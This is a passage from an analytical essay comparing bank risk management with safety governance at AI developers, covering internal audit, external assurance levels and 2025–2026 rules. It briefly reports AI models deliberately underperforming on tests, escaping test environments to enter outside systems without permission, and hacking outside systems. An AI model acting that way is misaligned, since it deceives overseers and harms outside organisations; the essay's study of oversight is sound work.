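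The study doesn't solve the selection problem either. It measured governance in 2006 and returns afterwards, so the crisis losses can't have caused the reporting lines it recorded. But boards that took risk seriously may have both asked to hear from the risk chief and kept the bank out of trouble. Aebi and colleagues wrote that they had no valid way to correct for this statistically.

Their less famous results for risk committees may be more useful. Banks with a dedicated risk committee did worse than banks without one, unless the committee met often. In most versions of their calculation, the benefit of frequent meetings offsets the disadvantage of having a committee at about six or seven meetings a year. This fits the idea of decoupling, since a committee that rarely meets may exist mainly for outsiders to see. The sample is again small, since only about 20 of the 85 banks had a risk committee.

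Banks with more independent directors, or more directors with finance backgrounds, did no better in the crisis and in some comparisons did worse, although both are usually considered good governance. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed managers to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. If so, giving the chief risk officer access to the board helps only when the board wants less risk than the chief executive does.

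### Did risk chiefs bring in more risk?

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin studied large American banks' use of derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. Banks can use one as insurance or as a bet. Many banks appointed CROs around the turn of the century, when regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking. Those banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives then rose sharply. Pernell and colleagues argue that the CROs helped cause the increase.

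They propose two mechanisms. The first is how risk chiefs saw their job. Executives who wanted growth had little use for someone who only said no, so risk experts offered to help the bank earn as much as possible for each unit of risk. Pernell told the University of Toronto that risk experts "played up their ability to maximize profits". In a press release from the American Sociological Association, she said they saw the safety margin below a bank's risk limits as a waste of shareholders' money. Derivatives let them take the bank right up to those limits. A risk chief who thinks this way can be entirely independent of the traders and still approve what they want to do.

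The second mechanism is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something bad afterwards. Pernell and colleagues argue that once a bank had a senior executive in charge of risk, managers elsewhere could assume that somebody else was dealing with it, and they policed their own trades less carefully. This is a serious objection to any central risk or safety office, however good its staff are, because hundreds of people outside the office may become less careful.

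The appointment came before the derivatives, which helps with the selection problem but doesn't solve it, because a bank that planned to trade more derivatives had a good reason to hire a risk chief first. Ellul and Yerramilli's data give this explanation some support, since banks that already traded more derivatives tended to score higher on their index the following year.

A bank can hold more derivatives without being in more danger. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk functions had lower tail risk even though they tended to have larger derivatives businesses. Both studies could therefore be right. A risk chief might persuade a bank to trade more derivatives and to handle them better than its competitors do. That would benefit the bank in most years but hurt everyone if the whole market for those derivatives collapsed.

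### What happened when the law required a risk chief?

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed it gave researchers something closer to an experiment. Banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer. Some already had both, while others had to change. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to study 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Its main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

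One study compared the change in risk at banks that the law forced to appoint a chief risk officer with the change at banks of similar size that already complied. This handles selection bias better than the other studies do, because a bank that makes the appointment only under legal pressure hasn't shown that it is cautious.

After 2010, risk fell a good deal both at the 14 banks that had to set up a risk committee and at the 38 that already had one. It fell no faster at the 14. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, and again found no clear effect of the committee.

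The study's results on risk chiefs seem to show very little either way. Risk at the banks that had to appoint one ended up higher than the comparison predicted, by about 23 percent of the typical level. But only four banks had to appoint one, compared with 19 that already had a risk chief. Risk at the 19 had also risen more steeply during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards, which could make the four look worse even if their new risk chiefs were not at fault. The effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, and they found no clear increase in derivatives trading or in the expected chance of default.

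The result for committees is more solid, but it concerns only whether a committee existed, met every quarter and had an independent head. Balasubramanyan and colleagues couldn't tell from public filings whether committee members understood risk, or whether a risk chief really reported to both the committee and the chief executive. They suggest that some banks may have filled the posts without giving anyone power. Banks used the word "risk" an average of 170 times per yearly filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but the increase could reflect either greater care about risk or just more cautious legal drafting.

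Their findings are easy to reconcile with Ellul and Yerramilli's, since a bank that gives its risk chief real standing may become safer, while one that creates the post to satisfy a regulator may not. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), Ellul's review of the research, argues that ordinary governance may be unable to restrain risk-taking in banks, so they need a strong, independent risk function. Regulators can require a bank to appoint a risk chief much more easily than they can require its risk function to be strong.

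Regulators may do better to require particular practices. *Risk governance*, a study of American bank holding companies that adopted heightened standards after regulators intervened, found that banks performed better when their boards set and used a risk appetite. It also found that this practice was strongly associated with tail risk. These findings are encouraging for detailed standards, but well-run banks may have been the quickest to adopt them.

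| Study | Banks and period | Finding | Answer to the selection problem | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 US bank holding companies, 1995–2010 | One step up the index went with 5 to 13 percent lower tail risk | Compares each bank with itself, and uses changes at similar banks | Measures standing, not power to stop anything |
| Aebi and colleagues | 372 US banks, 85 for reporting lines, 2007–2008 | Much better returns if the risk chief reported to the board | Measures governance before the crisis | Seven banks against six |
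| Pernell and colleagues | Large US banks, 1995–2010 | More new derivatives after a risk chief arrived | Looks at holdings after the appointment | Banks may hire a risk chief because they plan to trade more |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 US banks, 2005–2015 | Compulsory committees did not reduce risk | Uses a law that forced some banks to change | Only four banks had to appoint a risk chief |

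### When does a risk manager's independence fail?

None of these studies shows how an independent risk manager comes to approve a bad trade. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) offers a simple mathematical model of this. A trader chooses between two investments that are worth the same on average, one riskier than the other. Both the trader and the risk manager see a signal about which investment will pay off, which is right more often than not. The trader picks an investment, and the risk manager approves or refuses it.

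The trader gets a bonus if an investment succeeds and pays nothing if it fails, so the trader tends to prefer riskier investments, which pay more when they succeed. The risk manager also gets some reward if an approved investment succeeds, but has to weigh this against the cost of the capital the investment ties up.

The interesting case is when the signal favours the safer investment. The trader will choose it only if

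θ × F(θ × h₂) × g₂ > (1 − θ) × F((1 − θ) × h₁) × g₁

θ is the chance that the signal is right. The trader's bonus for a success is g₂ with the safer investment and g₁ with the riskier one, and the risk manager's corresponding rewards are h₂ and h₁. F gives the chance that capital is cheap enough for the risk manager to approve. Each side of the formula is the chance of success times the chance of approval times the bonus.

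Suppose the signal is right 70 percent of the time, the cost of capital is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the risk manager earns 1 for any success. The risk manager approves the safer investment 70 percent of the time and the riskier one 30 percent of the time. The trader can expect 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the safer bonus or 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the riskier one, so the trader follows the signal unless the riskier bonus is more than 5.4 times as large. The table shows this threshold for several arrangements, using the same invented numbers and setting the trader's safer bonus at 1.

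| Arrangement | The trader ignores the signal if the riskier bonus is more than |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks the trader | 2.3 times the safer one |
| The risk manager gets the same reward for any success | 5.4 times |
| The risk manager's reward doubles for the riskier investment | 2.7 times |
| The risk manager gets the same reward, but the trader can offer a favour for approval | 3.7 times |
| The risk manager gets the same reward, and the bank adds 0.2 to the cost of capital for investments that go against the signal | 16 times |

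A trader can resist more than twice as much temptation when there is an independent risk manager. But a risk manager who shares in the profits of risky trades is barely better than none. Even if the risk manager's pay is perfectly neutral, a large enough bonus for the trader makes the arrangement fail. A bank can therefore weaken its risk function without changing it, by paying its traders more for big wins. Moving into assets with larger possible gains and losses has the same effect.

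Landier and colleagues have in mind an ordinary favour, such as a better-paid job on the trading side, though it could also be a bribe. They mention Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised trades cost the French bank Société Générale about €5 billion in 2008. Kerviel had once worked in the back office, and the bank's own investigators suspected that an employee who processed trades had colluded with him.

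The extra charge for capital is the strongest remedy in the table, because it makes a dubious trade look expensive to the person who approves it. But it works only if the charge reflects the real risk. UBS gave its traders the bank's cheap funding at the same price whatever they did with it. A bank that bases its charges on market prices will set them too low when the whole market is complacent, as it was in 2006.

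The model assumes that the risk manager sees the same signal as the trader, so it does little to explain the failure at UBS, where risk controllers didn't understand what was in the mortgage securities. Landier and colleagues also didn't test the model on data. It is mainly useful for showing that a risk manager's independence depends on other people's pay as well as on the risk manager's own position.

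### Four failures since the crisis

Large banks have had plenty of risk officers since 2008, and some have still failed badly. A big loss does not by itself prove that risk management failed. Stulz (2022) argues in *Risk Management Failures* that a bank can assess a risk correctly, reasonably decide to take it, and lose. In the four cases below, however, official or commissioned investigations found that staff had broken limits, softened warnings or left important jobs unfilled. These cases include only banks that got into trouble, and nobody has written a similar report on banks where risk managers did much the same and nothing happened.

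#### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives traded by its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. Other traders called the man behind the trades the London Whale because his positions were so large.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the office had breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In January its trades helped push the whole bank over a limit on possible daily losses. The chief executive and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary increase, and soon after, the office switched to a new model that roughly halved its measured risk. Another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage", but it turned out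 to be very close to the actual loss.

Risk managers had little independence in the office that made the trades. JPMorgan's own task force found in January 2013 that some of them did not feel able to challenge the traders or take their concerns higher. The office had no chief risk officer until early 2012. The bank also had an independent central risk function with a respected chief, but it paid much less attention to an office that was supposed to be investing cautiously. The central risk staff didn't look closely enough to object to the trades, so nobody had to overrule them.

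#### Wells Fargo

Under heavy pressure to meet sales targets, employees in Wells Fargo's branches opened perhaps two million accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Regulators fined the bank $185 million in September 2016, and its independent directors published an investigation in April 2017.

The investigators blamed the bank's decentralised structure for much of the delay in dealing with the problem. The branch business, known as the Community Bank, had its own risk staff, who answered mainly to the executive who ran the business and set its sales targets. The corporate risk chief had limited authority over them. In May 2015, managers told the board's risk committee that the bank had dismissed 230 employees over improper sales. The directors learned only from the 2016 settlement that the number was about 5,300 over five years.

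Of the four cases, this one shows a lack of independence most clearly. The risk staff were close enough to the business to see what was happening, but they reported to the person with the most to lose from a full account of it. Making them more independent might not have been enough, because central staff in legal, audit and human resources also saw parts of the problem and tended to handle each complaint separately and defer to the business.

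Wells Fargo moved its business-line risk staff under the corporate risk function, but this remedy did not work quickly. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its governance and risk management, and it lifted the ban only in June 2025.

#### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos, an American investment firm that had borrowed heavily to bet on a few shares, could not pay its debts. The bank had earned about $16 million from Archegos the year before.

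The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for Credit Suisse's board and reported in July 2021. It found no fraud. Both the business's own risk team and a separate credit risk department in the second line knew that Archegos was far over its limits, at one point in 2020 by more than ten times. They discussed the problem for months and asked Archegos for more collateral, but didn't insist when it put them off. In mid-March 2021, while Archegos was ignoring a new proposal for collateral, the bank paid it $2.4 billion it was owed on its gains. The bank's most senior executives seem to have learned how large the exposure was only days before the default.

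The credit risk department was independent in this case but hardly used its independence. No trader had to overrule its staff, because they never pressed their objection hard enough. The model of the trader and the risk manager fits the case badly, because $16 million is a small temptation for a bank of that size. The normalisation of deviance may explain it better, since after months over the limit, another week no longer looked like an emergency. A rule that automatically stopped new trades at a certain point would probably have helped more than giving the risk chief a higher rank.

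#### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

The bank's CRO stepped down in April 2022, and a successor did not start until around the new year. The bank had more than $200 billion in assets but no permanent head of risk for about eight months, while interest rates rose faster than they had in decades. A Federal Reserve rule already required a bank of its size to have a CRO.

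The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of SVB's failure points to problems that began before the bank lost its risk chief. SVB had broken its limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, its managers responded to another breach by changing an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits in the bank. This lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds the bank held. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates, because they were more worried that falling rates would reduce its profits.

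SVB's lack of a risk chief was therefore mostly irrelevant. A strong one might have resisted the new assumption, and the long vacancy shows how little urgency the directors felt. But the danger was visible and easy to understand, and supervisors had also seen much of it. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Its managers and directors had the figures and preferred assumptions that let them keep the bonds.

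## Can the banks' model work at an AI developer?

Banks have used the three lines model for more than twenty years and have had some major failures. The researchers who recommend it to AI developers know this, but developers started with much less risk management in place. Schuett wrote in 2022 that their risk management seemed less advanced than in aviation or banking.

An AI developer can easily copy a bank's reporting lines, but a bank's risk function may depend more on its loss records, capital rules and resident supervisors, which the developer can't copy.

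### Who would be in each line?

In Schuett's version, the first line starts with the manager of an AI product or, at a research laboratory, the researcher who leads a project. Responsibility then rises through middle managers to the executive in charge of research or product. Schuett prefers a single executive at the top, because sharing the responsibility can dilute it.

The second line is the risk management team, under a chief risk officer (CRO), and the legal and compliance team. Lawyers belong to the first line if they are responsible for making the company comply with the law, and to the second if they only give opinions.

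Internal audit is the third line, and it reports to the board's audit committee. Most directors work part time and get their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee, so Schuett thinks they need an independent ally inside the company. Big technology companies already have internal auditors, but they often neglect harm to society. In 2022 the smaller laboratories usually had none.

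The table shows how the lines might divide the work on a model that may help a novice make a pathogen. The last column is an illustration and does not come from Schuett.

| Line | Who belongs to it | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research lead or product manager, up to the responsible executive | Order the tests, add safeguards, and propose a release |
| Second | Risk team under a CRO, with legal and compliance | Ask whether the testers tried hard enough, and compare the result with the company's limit |
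| Third | Internal audit | Find out later whether anyone answered the second line's questions, and tell the board |

Schuett expects this to help mainly by exposing gaps. Two teams may each assume that the other is handling a risk, or a procedure may seem sound but fail in practice. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly in a test. Teams could miss this kind of risk because it affects every subject and belongs to no single specialist. A second line that covers all subjects would be a natural place to deal with it.

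But adding lines of defense can make the people in each line feel less responsible. Schuett quotes a common complaint about the model, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A research lead who knows that two other groups will check the work may check it less carefully, much as managers at banks may have relaxed once a CRO arrived.

### Should the safety team become the second line?

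Schuett's answer is a cautious no. Technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do second-line work, but in 2022 they rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. Schuett prefers to expand the existing risk team's role and advises against creating a new risk team just for AI, because that might confuse people about who was responsible. The safety team would stay where it is and the risk team would learn about AI, which is almost the reverse of folding a safety team into enterprise risk management (ERM).

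Part of this reasoning is out of date, because OpenAI and Google now have staff whose job is to assess catastrophic risks under published frameworks. The existing risk team may also be slow to learn. Schuett found that risk teams at big technology companies focused mostly on matters such as lawsuits and reputation, and Meta's risk organisation developed around a privacy settlement. Critics of the model in banking have pointed out that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. A privacy lawyer reviewing a biology test is very vulnerable to this problem, because the lawyer doesn't know what a thorough tester would have tried.

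A better argument for Schuett's conclusion is that many safety researchers build safeguards, so they would have to challenge their own work if they became the second line.

A developer could instead divide the team. The researchers who train models to refuse dangerous requests would stay with the engineers, and some of the testers who measure what a model can do would move to the CRO's department. But testers and researchers learn a lot from each other, and they would probably learn less in separate departments.

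### What would internal auditors look at?

Gomez and colleagues place a middle level of auditing between audits of a model's capabilities and audits of governance. It covers the systems around the model. Auditors check who can reach the model's weights (the numerical settings that a thief would need to copy), whether the logs record what they should, and whether staff respond to alarms. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills for this. An IT auditor visiting OpenAI in early 2026 might have noticed that the company wasn't monitoring every run in which a model could use tools.

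An audit at only one level can mislead. When hackers broke into Equifax, an American credit agency, in 2017, the company had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had failed to patch a flaw it knew about. An auditor who read only the policies might have passed the company.

How much assurance an auditor can give depends on access. An auditor who sees only organisation charts and written procedures can confirm that a rule exists and looks sensible. To find out whether people follow it, the auditor has to interview staff and read incident records, and checking a model's test results may require the raw logs. Gomez and colleagues want auditors who lack this access to state that they offer only limited assurance. Developers have a fair reason to hesitate, because every extra person with access to a model is someone a spy could target. They could let auditors work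 in a sealed environment for a limited time and record everything they do.

#### Too slow to stop a launch

Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models doubles about every six months, so an annual audit may soon be out of date. Apart from continuous automated checks, the fastest formal option they consider is a rapid review after an unexpected event, which takes six to eight weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, which is less time than such a review takes.

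Internal auditors therefore can't do much about a particular launch. They can find out afterwards whether the people who were supposed to object saw the evidence in time, which may change what happens at the next launch.

#### Employees or outsiders?

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or keep a small internal team that brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues think the third option offers the best balance. The company's chief audit executive can see the most sensitive material, and the specialists bring skills and some credibility with outsiders.

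In one example, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage its work. It then had METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the assessment. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and saw little of the sensitive evidence directly. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but METR had to trust the answers.

None of this is supported by results from a developer that tried it. The evidence that internal audit works in other industries is also fairly limited. Schuett cites a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. That finding reflects what managers believed, and managers who have just been through an audit have a strong motive to believe it was worthwhile.

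### How much confidence does an outside audit deserve?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until it disbanded, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have experience of auditing but also a stake in expanding it.

Level 1 is the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for developers of frontier models,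 and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Two developers could both announce a clean external audit even if one auditor had read only the company's own documents and the other had interviewed its staff and examined its logs.

Level 2 is more useful for judging a safety team's influence. At this level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions and uses models internally, with access to governance records and figures on who gets computing power. An auditor with those records could check whether a safety team received the chips it was promised, or whether the test results that reached the chief executive matched what the testers wrote.

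The auditor also has to be independent of the company, which is difficult when the company pays for the audit. At HBOS, the firm that found no merit in Paul Moore's allegations was also the bank's auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, as one does for accounting firms in the United States.

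### What do the rules require inside the company?

Three sets of rules or promises now cover the internal structure of AI developers, and they differ a lot in whether they require anyone to be independent.

#### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. Commitment 8 of the code's safety and security chapter covers who is responsible for managing systemic risks, including catastrophic ones.

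A signatory has to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the management of these risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their owners, and giving assurance that the whole process is adequate. This is the three lines model, overseen by the board, though it isn't called that. Gomez and colleagues point out that a company must report the results of the assurance work to its board or an equivalent body, but can choose how to organise that work and who does it.

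The Code goes further in one example of how a company can meet the commitment. The company puts an executive, such as a CRO, in charge of support and monitoring, and that executive must not also run research or product development. This arrangement requires real independence, but a company may meet the commitment in another way.

OpenAI's structure seems to fit this description poorly, because the company put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety in July 2026. It may have given the monitoring job to a different executive, or it may rely on another route. Under the Code, a signatory's board should also ensure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

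The regulator can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the AI Act, but not merely for departing from the Code. A developer that ignores the Code still has to show the regulator that it complies with the Act by other means.

#### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most fully to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it and how the company uses outsiders to assess its models.

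The law doesn't require a CRO, a board committee or a separate safety team. A developer could write that its head of research approves every safety assessment, and it would comply as long as this was true. Because the law only requires disclosure, its value depends on whether anyone reads the disclosures and objects. The law also makes decoupling riskier, because a company that publishes a procedure and then skips it has broken the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of the revenue that brings a company under these rules.

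#### The White House accord

The two-page accord of 29 September 2026 is the most specific about structure and the weakest on enforcement. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording. Under the accord, the companies will have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities, especially those related to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that stop the models from breaking into other systems. They will empower an internal team to make sure the controls work and any problems get fixed. An independent external auditor will assess the same controls. The team and the auditor will both report to an independent committee of the board.

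In the accord, the companies promise an independent auditor and an independent board committee, but they promise only to "empower" the internal team, the group most likely to know about a bad test result before a launch. A research executive could head that team without breaking the accord.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met members of the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's statement on the new deadlines, and Stan lists all five.

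| What each company has promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up the internal safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint the outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have the board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The order is a little odd, because the auditor arrives a month before the standards are due. Each company also seems free to write its own standards. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the companies say only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet.

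The accord contains no penalties. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump, who called it morally binding, said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

People who audit technology companies have complained that the accord leaves their trade unregulated. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) similarly argues that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. Both pieces come from people whose firms could sell more audits under stricter rules, but their complaint is valid because, judging by the accord's published wording, a level 1 audit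 would satisfy it.

A news story from the day of the signing is a good test of the four layers. Basu relates a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, a board committee would receive reports from the internal team, so the directors might have learned of such warnings. However, the team's managers could leave its disagreement with executives out of those reports. The OCC expects a bank's risk staff to tell the board about such disagreements, but the accord sets no similar expectation.

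| | EU Code, Commitment 8 | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Four responsibilities, from oversight to assurance | Whatever the company describes in public | Controls, internal team, external auditor and board committee |
| Independence from research and product | Yes, if the company takes the route the Code describes | Not required | Only for the auditor and the board committee |
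| Cost of a breach | Indirect, through fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

### What banks have that AI developers lack

#### A record of losses

A large bank has data on thousands of loans that went bad, so its risk managers can estimate fairly well how many of this year's car loans will fail. Such data are much less useful for predicting rare disasters. UBS relied on past prices and badly underestimated what its supposedly safest mortgage securities could lose.

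For its worst risks, an AI developer is always in UBS's position. Suppose it has released 30 models without a catastrophe, and assume that every release carries the same chance p of causing one. The chance of 30 clean releases in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰

Suppose a developer has had 30 clean releases, each with the same independent probability p of a serious failure. The chance of that record is (1 − p)^30, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 9.5 percent. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore can't rule out a risk of nearly one in ten per release. To rule out a risk of one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 clean releases. The calculation is also too optimistic, because the next model will be more capable than any of the previous 30.

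Developers have a growing record of less serious events. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. A risk team could count such cases and look for a trend, as airlines do with near misses. That would help with security but reveal almost nothing about the risk from biological weapons.

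#### Capital rules

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, and riskier loans require more of it. Because capital is expensive, a loan becomes less profitable when a risk manager rates it as dangerous. The lender then has a reason to look for a safer one, without the risk manager having to persuade anyone. In Landier and colleagues' model, an extra charge for capital restrained a trader more than the risk manager's independence did.

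AI developers have no equivalent. Rating a model as dangerous doesn't make it more expensive to release, so a risk officer has to persuade people. A developer could create an internal price by requiring more safety testing and monitoring for more capable models and charging the research team for it. OpenAI's new monitoring is a modest example.

Insurance could do the same job from outside the developer, if insurers charged more for a model with weak safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover when buying from frontier developers. But insurers also set prices from past losses, so they would have the same trouble with rare catastrophes.

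#### Supervisors on the premises

American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year round. The examiners can ask for any document, talk to the risk staff without the chief executive present, and return to check whether the bank has fixed a problem. At Eastern, the university whose laboratory safety staff Huising and Silbey studied, junior coordinators had influence partly because inspectors were certain to come back.

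No AI developer has anything like this, so a safety specialist there can't count on an outside official to ask the question managers would rather avoid. The United States has a centre for AI standards and safety in its Commerce Department, but even its independence from politics is in question. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre's officials had begun to report informally to an office of the White House, which has been promoting American dominance in AI.

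Supervisors can't guarantee that a bank will be safe either. Silicon Valley Bank failed with many supervisory findings unresolved, but those findings at least created a record that its directors had to respond to.

#### Losses that fall mainly on the firm

When a bank makes bad loans, its shareholders lose money first, and they can lose a lot. Others can be hurt too, as taxpayers and millions of borrowers were in 2008, but an independent risk chief who protects the bank usually protects its depositors as well.

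This link is much weaker at an AI developer. A company can't lose more than it owns, but an engineered epidemic could do many times that much harm to people who never bought its product. According to Basu, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but most of that harm would fall on people other than the investors.

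Even if a CRO has perfect access to the board and reports accurately, the directors might therefore see their job as mainly protecting the company's value. Even among banks, those with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, perhaps because the boards wanted the same risks as the shareholders. Some developers have tried to change their directors' role. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but outsiders have little means of forcing them to do so.

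#### Experts who don't work for the traders

UBS's risk controllers didn't understand its mortgage securities well enough, but the bank could have hired people who did. Thousands of people can value a bond, and many of them have never wanted to be traders.

Few people can judge whether a test of a new AI model was thorough, and most of them either build models or work closely with those who do. Banking standards expect auditors not to review activities they recently ran, so a developer that follows them may have to make its best-qualified candidates wait before they start. If it waives the rule, its second and third lines (risk oversight and internal audit) will consist largely of people reviewing their friends' work.

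A mixed team is probably the best available option. A few former builders would know where to look, and colleagues with a background in audit or aviation safety would be more willing to hold up a project over a missing document. Training enough of them would take a few years.

### How a lawsuit can outrank a pandemic

The lack of loss data and the harm to outsiders both affect scores in the risk register. On a scale from 1 to 5, a deadly pathogen can score lower than a day-long outage, partly because the scale has a maximum. Using dollars removes the maximum, but the pathogen can still score lower.

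Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion expects a copyright lawsuit this year, with a 60 percent chance of losing $300 million. Its risk team also thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody will use its model to start an epidemic that kills a million people and destroys the company. These numbers are invented, but American regulators do value a life at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, which puts the deaths at $13 trillion.

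| Entry in the register | Chance this year | Loss if it happens | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit, cost to the company | 60 percent | $300 million | $180 million |
| Epidemic, cost to the company | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| Epidemic, cost to the victims | 1 in 10,000 | $13 trillion | $1.3 billion |
| Epidemic, cost to the victims, with a lower estimate of the chance | 1 in 100,000 | $13 trillion | $130 million |

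If the register counts only the company's losses, the lawsuit ranks above the epidemic, even though the risk team has scored both honestly and assumed that the epidemic would cost the company everything. Once the team also counts the harm to victims, the epidemic becomes about seven times as important as the lawsuit.

But in the last row the lawsuit ranks first again, only because one estimated probability is ten times lower. No developer has the evidence to tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from a chance of 1 in 100,000. A product manager who wants to launch can therefore reverse the ranking by arguing, perhaps sincerely, that the risk team has been a little pessimistic, without hiding a test result or overruling anyone.

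Multiplying chance by loss also treats an annual bill and a single disaster as interchangeable. A company can pay $180 million every year and keep operating, but it could not recover from the epidemic. Banks have long known this, so their risk managers focus heavily on the worst few days of the year.

### Limits outside the scoring

A defender of ERM can reply that nobody has to decide about the epidemic this way. Banks rank many of their risks, but they also set limits, and a trader who reaches a limit isn't supposed to get a higher one because the next trade looks profitable. A developer could likewise bar the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon until its safeguards pass a stated test, whatever the register shows. The risk would still be in the register, with an owner and a budget.

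This reply is strong because a limit of this kind depends on what the model can do. Testers can measure that at least roughly, without guessing how often terrorists will try to use the model. OpenAI and Google already have such thresholds in their frameworks. The scoring problem is therefore a reason to keep those thresholds separate when a safety team's findings move into the company's general risk system. Otherwise, a risk officer who wants consistency might turn them into ordinary entries.

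Banking experience is more useful for showing how to keep a limit once it gets in the way of business. Lehman's managers raised their limit three times in about a year, and OpenAI is rewriting its framework just as its models reach the highest level. A developer could allow only an independent board committee to change a threshold, require it to publish its reasons, and ban changes while a model close to the threshold awaits release. Some changes would still be right, since people set the first thresholds with very little evidence. An outside auditor could check whether a change was based on new evidence or made only to meet a launch date.

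Unlike scoring, hard limits also give a research team a strong reason not to look for better ways of prompting its model. If the limit is 60, a model that scores 59 can be released but one that scores 61 can't, so a tester who finds a better prompt can push the model over the limit and block its release. The people who decide how hard to test a model therefore need to be outside the team that wants to release it, even if the testers work alongside the engineers.

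## Who can stop a release, and how does an objection reach them?

A limit on dangerous capabilities works only if the tester who finds that a model has crossed it can get word to somebody with the power to hold the release. That word usually travels through managers. Suppose four of them stand between the tester and the chief executive, and each passes on a sound objection with a probability of 0.8. The chance that it arrives is

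0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

Sound objections pass through four managers before reaching the chief executive. Each manager forwards four out of five, so about 41 percent arrive. With two managers, 64 percent would arrive.

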